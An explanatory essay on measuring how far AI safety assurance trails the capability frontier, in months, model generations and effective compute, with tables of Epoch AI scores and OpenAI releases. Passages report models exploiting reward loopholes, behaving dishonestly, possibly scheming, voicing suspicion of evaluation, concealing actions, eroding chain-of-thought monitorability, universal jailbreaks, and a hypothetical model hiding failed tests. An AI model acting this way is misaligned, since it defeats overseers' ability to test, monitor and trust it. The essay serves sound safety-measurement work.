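# Measuring how far AI safety trails AI capability: model generations, calendar time or effective compute

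## What a safety lag is and what must be fixed before it can be measured

A safety lag is the distance between the most capable AI system that exists and the most capable one that someone has shown to be safe enough for its use. The lag arises because much of the safety work cannot start until a model is trained, though some can be done on half-trained versions. Testers find out what the model can do, engineers build protections against the dangers that turn up, and reviewers check the developer's reasoning. Meanwhile, the developer is already training the next model, so a stronger one usually exists by the time the checks are complete.

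More than 100 independent experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* (2026) summarises their view that AI systems are improving faster than the methods for regulating them, assuring them and managing their risks. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers complain that developers give them short testing windows and limited access, and that many of the strongest models have outgrown the existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). These accounts make it plausible that safety work trails capability, but they don't measure the lag. Several questions of definition have to be settled before anyone can.

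### The two frontiers

The capability frontier is the most capable AI system that exists at a given date, whether its developer has released it or uses it only internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" more loosely, for any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. That definition works well for deciding which companies to audit, but it is too wide for measuring a lag because it can include both the leading system and one that trails it by several models.

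Assurance means the tests, safeguards and arguments that justify confidence that a particular system is safe enough for its use. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, uses the term for a similar collection of techniques for measuring a system's quality and reliability, among other things. The intended use matters because a model that is safe enough for a dozen vetted researchers may be far from safe enough to release as a public chatbot, or to run as an agent (a system that takes actions with software tools) with access to a company's servers.

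The assurance frontier is the most capable system for which someone has met a stated standard of assurance. A small model that meets that standard the week it comes out does not advance the frontier if a more capable model has already met it.

The assurance frontier can move backward, which the capability frontier practically never does. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can be accurate when it is reached but misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the system around the model. A new tool, a looser filter or a different safety classifier (a program that screens what goes into and comes out of the model) can change how much harm the system can do. If a developer assures a system in March and gives it web access in April, the system is, strictly speaking, unassured until someone redoes the checks that the change affects.

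### What counts as assured

The least demanding standard in common use is that testers have measured the model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can write working attack code. These tests can finish within weeks, sometimes before release, but they provide no protection, and a model found to be dangerous still counts as tested. A stricter standard requires safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, screening its outputs and monitoring its users, along with evidence that these hold up when people try to get around them. A still stricter standard requires a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough, which people outside the company have checked and found adequate.

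The choice among these standards changes how long assurance takes. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly with the same kind of access customers have, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second level takes months at least and adds internal documents and staff interviews. The third is an engagement of several years with full access to the models, and the fourth is continuous verification meant to catch a company that is actively lying. These durations measure work with a company rather than the wait after each release, so they translate only roughly into a lag. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the two highest levels not yet feasible, so by either of those standards the assurance frontier contained no system and the safety lag was undefined in every unit.

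In one real case, two standards for assurance give different results. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on the danger that its models would automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the section, and METR (2026) did not think that it adequately supported its conclusion. The autonomy tests had saturated (the model scored too near the top for them to be informative), so, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. These objections are not evidence that the models were dangerous. But anyone who accepts a developer's own argument as assurance would have moved the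 assurance frontier forward in February, while anyone who requires outsiders to find the argument adequate would have left it where it was.

### Whether unreleased models count

Developers use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and they never release some models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new. A count that begins with released models leaves out the three recent models.

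Including unreleased models also changes the measured speed of the frontier. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model estimated that the company's progress had recently accelerated to 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR's estimate was 1.9 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed the difference to newer models in its data that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

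The capability frontier, as defined here, includes unreleased models, because a model can do harm inside a company if the company's own agents misbehave or someone steals it. Outsiders can rarely see where this frontier is. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically instead of being tied to public releases. Even so, any company could leave the pilot without METR disclosing it, and the findings were already dated when they appeared, since the assessment window closed on 16 March and METR published the report on 19 May (*Progress Report*, 2026).

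### Vertical and horizontal gaps

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) at OpenAI, sketched how capability and safety relate in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data. He writes that capability is improving exponentially. In his view alignment is improving too, and more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to meet the higher stakes. He lists as unsolved that models still give way to adversarial prompts, behave dishonestly, and exploit loopholes in how their training rewards them. He says the main aim of his research is to make the "alignment line" steeper.

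On a graph of safety against time, the gap between required and attained safety can be measured vertically, in points, or horizontally, in years. Suppose that the safety a system's stakes require rises from zero by 10 points a year on some scale, while the safety developers attain rises from zero by 8. After five years, the requirement is 50 and the attained level is 40. The vertical gap is how far systems fall short of the required safety at that date, which is 10 points. The horizontal gap is the time since the requirement passed the level developers have now attained. It is one year, because the requirement was 40 at the end of year four. After ten years, the gaps are 20 points and two years.

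People already measure other gaps in AI both vertically, by score, and horizontally, by time. *A view from DC*, IAPP's column on AI governance, reports a vertical gap between the top four models, which were 97 Elo points apart in 2023 and are now fewer than 25 apart (Elo is a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons, here votes by human users). The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a horizontal gap of four to eight months between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones.

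For safety, we would most like to know the vertical gap, but it is harder to measure because there is no agreed scale of safety. Its apparent size also depends on how the axis is drawn. If a use allows at most one serious failure in 10,000 tasks and a model fails once in 1,000, the gap is a factor of ten, or 0.09 percentage points, and an accurate chart could make it look enormous or negligible. Barak also worries that models are already aware enough of their situation that, if they began to scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own), even measuring their alignment would be hard.

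A safety lag is a horizontal gap. Knowing which systems have met the standard and how the systems rank in capability is enough to state one, without a scale of safety. This makes the lag measurable, but it also means that a model that narrowly misses the standard produces the same lag as one that fails it disastrously.

### One lag in three units

Suppose a developer releases a model every 6 months, beginning at month 0, and each model has 10 times the effective compute of the last. Effective compute is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model, multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same performance. Using 4 times the training compute with algorithms 2.5 times as efficient increases effective compute 10 times. For real models, the algorithmic factor is an estimate. The developer finishes assurance of each model, to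 whatever standard it has chosen, 9 months after release, and keeps no unreleased models in reserve.

At month 24 the developer releases a new model, which becomes the capability frontier. The model from month 12 was assured at month 21, and the model from month 18 will not be assured until month 27, so the month 12 model is the assurance frontier. A model generation is one step in a sequence of models, under a stated rule for what counts as a step. If every release counts as a step, the safety lag is two generations. In effective compute, the lag is a factor of 10 × 10 = 100.

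In months the answer is less tidy, because the same snapshot supports three figures.

| What one counts | At month 24 | Range over a release cycle | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the newest assured model came out | 12 months | 9 to 15 | How dated is the best model available to someone who will use only assured ones? |
| Time since a stronger model overtook it | 6 months | 3 to 9 | How long has a system stronger than any assured one been in existence? |
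| Time until today's model is assured | 9 months | 3 to 9 | How long would new releases have to stop for assurance to catch up? |

The 12-month figure matters to a hospital that buys only assured systems. The 6-month figure matters for a state hazard, which is danger that accrues for each month a system of a given capability exists. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates this from danger that comes with each gain in capability. The 9-month figure matters to someone proposing a pause.

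The figures disagree because capability rises in steps, with each release. If it rose smoothly, with a slightly better model every day and the same 9 months of assurance, all three would equal 9. With stepped releases, the frontier reaches a level on one date and leaves it on another, so the horizontal gap depends on which date one counts from. The lags in generations and effective compute also jump. At month 27 the model from month 18 becomes assured, and the lag falls overnight from two generations to one and from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. The release at month 30 reverses both changes. Two observers who measure the same steady developer three months apart could therefore report a lag that had doubled or halved, even though the developer's pace had not changed.

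The choice of definitions changes the numbers at least as much. If the standard were dangerous-capability tests alone, and the testers finished before each release, the lag at month 24 would be zero. If the standard were working safeguards that took 4 months to build and test, the model from month 18 would have met it at month 22, and the lag would be one generation. If the developer finished each model 6 months before releasing it, the model due out at month 30 would already exist at month 24. Counting that model would raise the original lag from two generations to three, a factor of 1,000 in effective compute.

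If the developer had released a model every 4 months instead of every 6, with the same tenfold steps and the same 9 months of assurance, the newest assured model at month 24 would still be the one from month 12, and the newest model would still need 9 months of assurance. But the lag would be three generations and a factor of 1,000 in effective compute. A company that speeds up can therefore hold its safety lag constant in months while the lag grows in generations and effective compute. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that how fast progress accelerates "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

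## Calendar time

Months are the most familiar of the three units. Researchers already have a method for computing a lag in months, but they use it to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models.

### Reading a lag from two dated curves

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch ranked the models by its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day in the period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available, found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it, and counted the days since.

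Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. By these scores, the frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level no later than 18 November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least 153 days, or about five months, behind when it was released.

Because the scores are estimates, Epoch's researchers resample the benchmark results many times, recompute the scores, and treat an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If they required its central estimate to be higher than the leader's, the average lag would be six months, so the treatment of near-ties alone changes the answer by half.

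The same procedure gives a safety lag if one replaces the open-weight curve with a record of assured systems. Let F(t) be the capability of the frontier at date t, and A(t) the capability of the best assured system at that date. Then the lag is

L(t) = t − s, where s is the last date on which F(s) ≤ A(t).

The calendar lag L is the time since a stronger model overtook the best assured one, which was 6 months in the earlier worked example. L grows by one month every month if no new system gains assurance, and it jumps if the assurance frontier moves backward.

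The average also depends on which days it includes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and subtracts the earliest date on which any closed model had reached an open model's score from that open model's release date. The result is 3.4 months for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. This method covers only release days, when the lag is shortest, whereas Epoch's average also includes the weeks between open-weight releases, when the lag grows.

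### What the method assumes

The formula uses only the order of the models, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the lag. This is an advantage over measuring in points. In the October 2025 edition of Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. In the May 2026 edition, o3 scored 147.3 and GPT-5 still scored 150.0. The gap shrank from 5.8 points to 2.7, but the models' release dates were still 113 days apart.

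The order does have to be right for the danger in question. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months on the general index. A developer that used a general index to measure how far its protections against hacking trailed could get the wrong answer.

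Equal scores also have to mean equal ability. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Data in *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggest that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though the post also warns that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would inflate the gap on private tests. The corresponding problem for safety is that a model may behave better under test than in use.

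Finally, measuring a lag in calendar time requires knowing both dates. This is easy for open-weight models, since releases are public. Epoch's frontier leaves out models without enough public results, including some that companies never release, so its estimate of the lag is probably too low. It is much harder to date when a system becomes assured, because that depends on the standard and on whose judgement counts. A safety lag in months can therefore look as precise as Epoch's figure even though one of its two dates is disputed.

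### The case for months

People who must respond to a new capability plan in calendar time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between open and closed models in cyber capability as "preparation time", when defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI put this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A hospital's security team can use that number directly, but would learn little from hearing that the gap was a factor of 30 in effective compute.

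Attackers can adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* includes the argument that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Software updates are another example. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser are public for a while before users receive them, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Better models make that interval more dangerous, but its length depends on how quickly Firefox ships updates and users install them.

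Most institutions also work in calendar time. Legislatures set deadlines by date, courts need time to hear both sides, and rival developers release models whether or not anyone else's safety work is finished. A reviewer who needs six weeks to check a safety argument needs six weeks whether the next model is slightly better or twice as good.

Measuring the lag in months also requires no theory of how AI progresses, no estimate of algorithmic gains and no rule for counting model generations. People who disagree about much else in AI can usually agree on a ranking and some dates.

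### How long assurance takes

Outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model. Testers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send, so they use up their requests before they can finish a large evaluation. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says the testing windows are short because developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

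These windows measure how long developers allow for testing, and adequate testing may take much longer. Short windows can also make the safety lag look shorter. Suppose a model counts as assured once outside testers have finished their work. If a developer cuts the window from three weeks to three days, assurance comes 18 days sooner and the lag in months shrinks, although the testers have learned less. A lag in months is therefore comparable over time only if the standard for assurance stays fixed.

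Testing just before release may also start too late. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable, misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, outside testing should start during training.

Testing sometimes starts late for reasons unrelated to the work. In a letter published in September 2026, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the British AI minister said AISI was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His statement followed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review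 was complete. A lag measured in months includes such waits, so it is suitable for measuring how long people are exposed but is a poor measure of how fast safety research is advancing.

Developers increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by reading an agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). AISI warned in May 2026 that the foundations of this oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties this oversight depends on through AISI's tests of unreleased models, and reported in December that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

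Losing a safety method is a worse problem than slow testing. If a developer's safety argument for one model depends on reading its chain of thought, and its successor's chain of thought reveals less, the developer can't show that the successor is safe by repeating the same work. It needs a new method, and nobody can say how many months that will take. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, as evidence that agents don't always behave as their developers intend.

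### A trial that finished behind the frontier

The best-documented example of slow evidence comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no LLMs, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

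The participants worked alone for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

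In the LLM group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and usually got further through each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

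The trial was weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the observed rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also cautioned against using the results to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

The paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then the same three companies had released the following models, not counting variants such as GPT-5 Pro. The scores are from Epoch's May 2026 table, where GPT-5, the highest-scoring model participants used, scores 150.0.

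| Released | Model | Days after the trial ended | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38 | 147.2 |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 | 143.1 |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 83 | 149.7 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 153.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94 | 149.9 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 111 | 153.7 |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 117 | 150.9 |
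| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 167 | 155.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 167 | 155.9 |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 179 | 152.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 156.6, came out the day after the paper's date.

Even if one accepts the trial as assurance for the models in it, which is generous, the lag on the day of publication depends on which model one credits. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 15 days. If one credits it anyway, the lag was at least three months, because Gemini 3 Pro had been ahead for 92 days. If one credits only the models that participants had from the start, the lag was more than six months, because the strongest of them in Epoch's table was o3, which GPT-5 had overtaken 195 days before publication.

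### Equal months, unequal gains

A lag that stays constant in months can conceal a growing gap in capability, as in the earlier example of a developer that speeds up its releases. AISI measures cyber capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human experts' time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. If the horizon doubles every D months, a frontier model that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI estimated D at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. With a three-month lag, the frontier model can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as the assured system can under the first estimate, and about 1.6 times as long under the second. If D fell to 2 months, the factor would be about 2.8.

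Part of the drop in D from 8 to 4.7 months came from re-estimating a trend already under way, so it doesn't prove that progress sped up by that much. But the gap in task length can widen even if the pace and the lag stay constant. Suppose the best assured system can manage a one-hour task, D is 4.7 months and the lag is three months. The frontier model can manage about 1.6 hours, a difference of 33 minutes. A year later the assured system manages 5.9 hours and the frontier model 9.1. The ratio is the same, but the difference is more than three hours.

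Progress is also uneven from month to month. In April 2026, two new closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen in testing. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A three-month lag therefore left defenders facing a new kind of attack if it included April, but not if it ended in March.

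On Epoch's broader index, the gap in months stayed proportional to the gap in capability. The average gap was 3.5 months or 7 points in the October 2025 edition, which covered the period since January 2023, and 4 months or 8 points in the May 2026 edition. Both work out to two points a month. This is weak evidence of stability, because the two editions used different methods and the uncertainty in the earlier figure ran from 0 to 14 points. But it suggests that months can be a fair proxy for a gap in general capability as long as the rate of progress stays the same.

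Months are still the only sensible unit for planning calendar-bound work, meaning work whose duration AI assistance does not shorten. Cells divide at their own rate, people have to install updates, and the law sets the length of notice periods. But the amount of danger that builds up while the work is being done may depend on how far the frontier moves in that time.

Calendar-bound work can also be a smaller part of the delay than it first appears. In the biology trial, the laboratory sessions took eight weeks, and the analysis, writing and other steps before publication took another 180 days. AI tools might well shorten much of the work after the sessions, but they could not have shortened the sessions much, because participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out during those eight weeks.

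## Model generations

Measuring the lag in generations shows how many new systems a developer built while the safety work was under way, which a lag in months leaves out. But the count depends on what makes a model new, and people who write about AI use at least five different rules.

### What makes a model new

The most familiar way to count model generations is by version number. Epoch AI did this when it assessed GPT-5, comparing the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61*, people had used "GPT-5" as shorthand for the next generation of AI since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the model OpenAI released under that name in August 2025 was not a step change over the company's other recent models. GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released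 two months earlier, so OpenAI had already delivered most of the improvement under other names.

Another rule counts pretraining runs, so models that share a run belong to one generation whatever their names. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), adjust the model. Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "the same underlying model", so together they could count as at most one new generation.

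One can also define a generation as a fixed multiple of training compute. By a common rule of thumb, each whole GPT number once meant about 100 times the compute of the last. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 and 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. That is an increase of about 210 times, while two generations under this rule would require 10,000 times. By this measure, GPT-5 came about 1.2 generations after GPT-3, rather than the two its name suggests.

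A model can also count as new when it sets a record on a capability index, whoever built it, or when its developer's staff start using it. The last of these rules fits the capability frontier best, because the frontier includes unreleased models, but it is the hardest for outsiders to apply.

### OpenAI from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's releases between November 2025 and November 2026 show how much the rules differ. The scores below differ slightly from the May 2026 scores above because they come from a later edition of Epoch's index. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* gives the order of the last three releases. OpenAI sells the Astra line for the hardest projects and Sol, a cheaper model, for everyday work.

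| Released | Version | Names | ECI of main model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Nov 2025 | 5.1 | GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | |
| 11 Dec 2025 | 5.2 | GPT-5.2, Pro | 153.3 | +3.7 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | 5.3 | Codex | 156.2 | +2.9 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | 5.4 | GPT-5.4, Pro; Mini and Nano on 17 Mar | 156.5 | +0.3 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | 5.5 | GPT-5.5, Pro; Instant on 5 May | 158.7 | +2.2 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | 5.6 | Sol, Terra, Luna | 161.1 | +2.4 |
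| Sep 2026 | 6 | Astra | | |
| A few weeks later | 6.1 | Sol | | |
| Nov 2026 | 6.2 | Astra, Sol | | |

Suppose that in November 2026 GPT-5.1 was still the newest model that met some standard of assurance. The safety lag would then be the number of steps from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2.

| Rule for a generation | Safety lag | What supplies the count |
|---|---|---|
| New whole number | 1 | GPT-6 |
| New version number | 8 | 5.2 to 5.6, then 6, 6.1 and 6.2 |
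| New model name | At least 17 | Every name in the table after GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI record on Epoch's index | 4 by early August | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Fixed multiple of compute | Unknown | Epoch lists training compute for GPT-5 but not for its successors |
| New pretraining run | Unknown | Names and scores do not reveal it |
| New model in internal use | Unknown | Only OpenAI has the full list |

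The same year of work at the same company therefore gives a lag of one generation or 17, depending on how generations are counted. The count by model name is a minimum, because Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* lists three versions of GPT-5.2 (Instant, Thinking and Pro) where Epoch lists two. GPT-5.6 adds three to the count by name but none to the count of models that set a new record, since its strongest version scores slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro.

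### Why safety work comes model by model

Counting models still makes sense because most assurance applies to one model and has to start again with the next. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reporting their abilities, test results and safeguards. By November it had released version 5.2 of both, with a new card.

Safety test results for one model are a poor guide to the next. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release in July 2026, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber capabilities "within hours". A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. OpenAI says it dealt with the problem before the release. That repair is evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, but finding out how well GPT-6 Astra would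 resist attacks two months later required testing it directly.

Safety can differ sharply between models released almost together, and a lag measured in months would barely separate them. The Center for AI Safety runs the same six tests on each frontier model, including tests of jailbreak resistance, lying under pressure and overconfidence, and averages the results into a risk score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score of any frontier model, at 33.6. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier, led the capability rankings but came ninth for safety.

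Anthropic compares its successive models with an automated test for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them do harm. In June 2026 it found that Mythos 5 had a low level of such behaviour, similar to Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before. Five months later, Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* quotes the company as finding that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any of its recent models. This makes the comparison harder to trust as a guide to how the models will behave in real use. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 was also better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, though Anthropic argued that its absolute performance on new tests of covert action was low enough to support the safety case.

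Counting models is most useful when each one helps to build the next. Developers use existing models to write training code, produce training data and grade the outputs of models in training. OpenAI has an internal index of how much a model can contribute to building improved successors, and the Center for AI Safety reports that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on it than GPT-5.5. Suppose a model has an undiscovered flaw, such as a habit of hiding failed tests, and the developer uses it to grade its successor. The successor may learn the habit too. Testers then have to recheck one descendant for each generation that passes before they find the flaw, and after three generations the last descendant may have learned from two flawed models. If the testers knew only that six months had passed, they could not tell how many models to recheck.

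The number of models also determines how much work testers face. Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by NDTV. NDTV itself counted at least 10 to 12 from the main American developers that month, including variants. If each needed its own safeguard tests, more than 25 models would have joined the testing queue that month, regardless of how much each improved on its predecessor.

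### How often the lead changes hands

An Epoch AI analysis, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) on 8 July, ranked models by their scores and counted the days between the release of each record-holder and the next. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models had led since then, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

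A later Epoch AI table, which lists models released up to at least 2 August 2026, extends the record. The days in the lead are the intervals between Epoch's release dates.

| Record-holder | Released | ECI | Gain on last record | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
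| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | At least 54 |

By this rule, the biology trial was four generations behind when Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, because four models had set records since its last laboratory session.

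The interval fell from a year to a couple of months in early 2024 and has changed much less since. Epoch's dates give a median of about nine weeks for the six leads that began in 2024, and about seven weeks for the ten that began between March 2025 and April 2026. By early August, Fable 5's lead had already lasted longer than most of those ten. This is evidence against the idea that generations must come faster as AI speeds up its own development, but it doesn't refute the idea, because each step could be getting larger and the list leaves out unreleased models.

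The steps in this list have become smaller since late 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes changes of leader as faster but smaller, and Epoch's later table shows the same pattern for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than 6 points in 2024, and no record since has raised it by more than 3.2. A lag of two records could therefore have covered 12 points of capability in late 2024, but covers about 4 in mid-2026.

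The list of records also changes, because Epoch re-estimates all its scores as it adds benchmarks and counts any increase as a new record, even one well inside the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 0.3 points in the July analysis, and Fable 5 leads again in the later table. Claude Opus 4.6 beat every model released before it on the July scores but fell just short on the later ones. A safety lag counted in records can therefore go up or down by one without anyone releasing or assuring a model.

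### What the names hide

Steps between version numbers are at least as uneven as steps between records. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, but GPT-5.2 gained 3.7 points. The margins of error are a few points, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but nothing suggests the steps are equal.

Models that share a version number can differ much more in capability than models from consecutive versions. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, about 15 points below GPT-5.5. Epoch puts recent frontier progress at 14 points a year, so the two models are more than a year of progress apart. An assurance result for "GPT-5.5" means little unless it specifies which model was tested.

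Developers also keep training models after naming them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and another version under the same name in October. The October version scores 4.3 points higher, a bigger gain than any between consecutive version numbers in the OpenAI table. Counting names would record no new generation, and a safety test from June would appear to cover the October model. Reinforcement learning makes this easy, because a developer can keep training the same base model and choose when to give the result a new name.

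Commercial pressure influences that choice. Storyboard18 reports that OpenAI rushed out GPT-5.2 after an internal "code red" over Google's Gemini 3, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved staff from other projects. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. A safety lag measured by counting releases across the industry would grow sooner because Google's launch brought forward OpenAI's.

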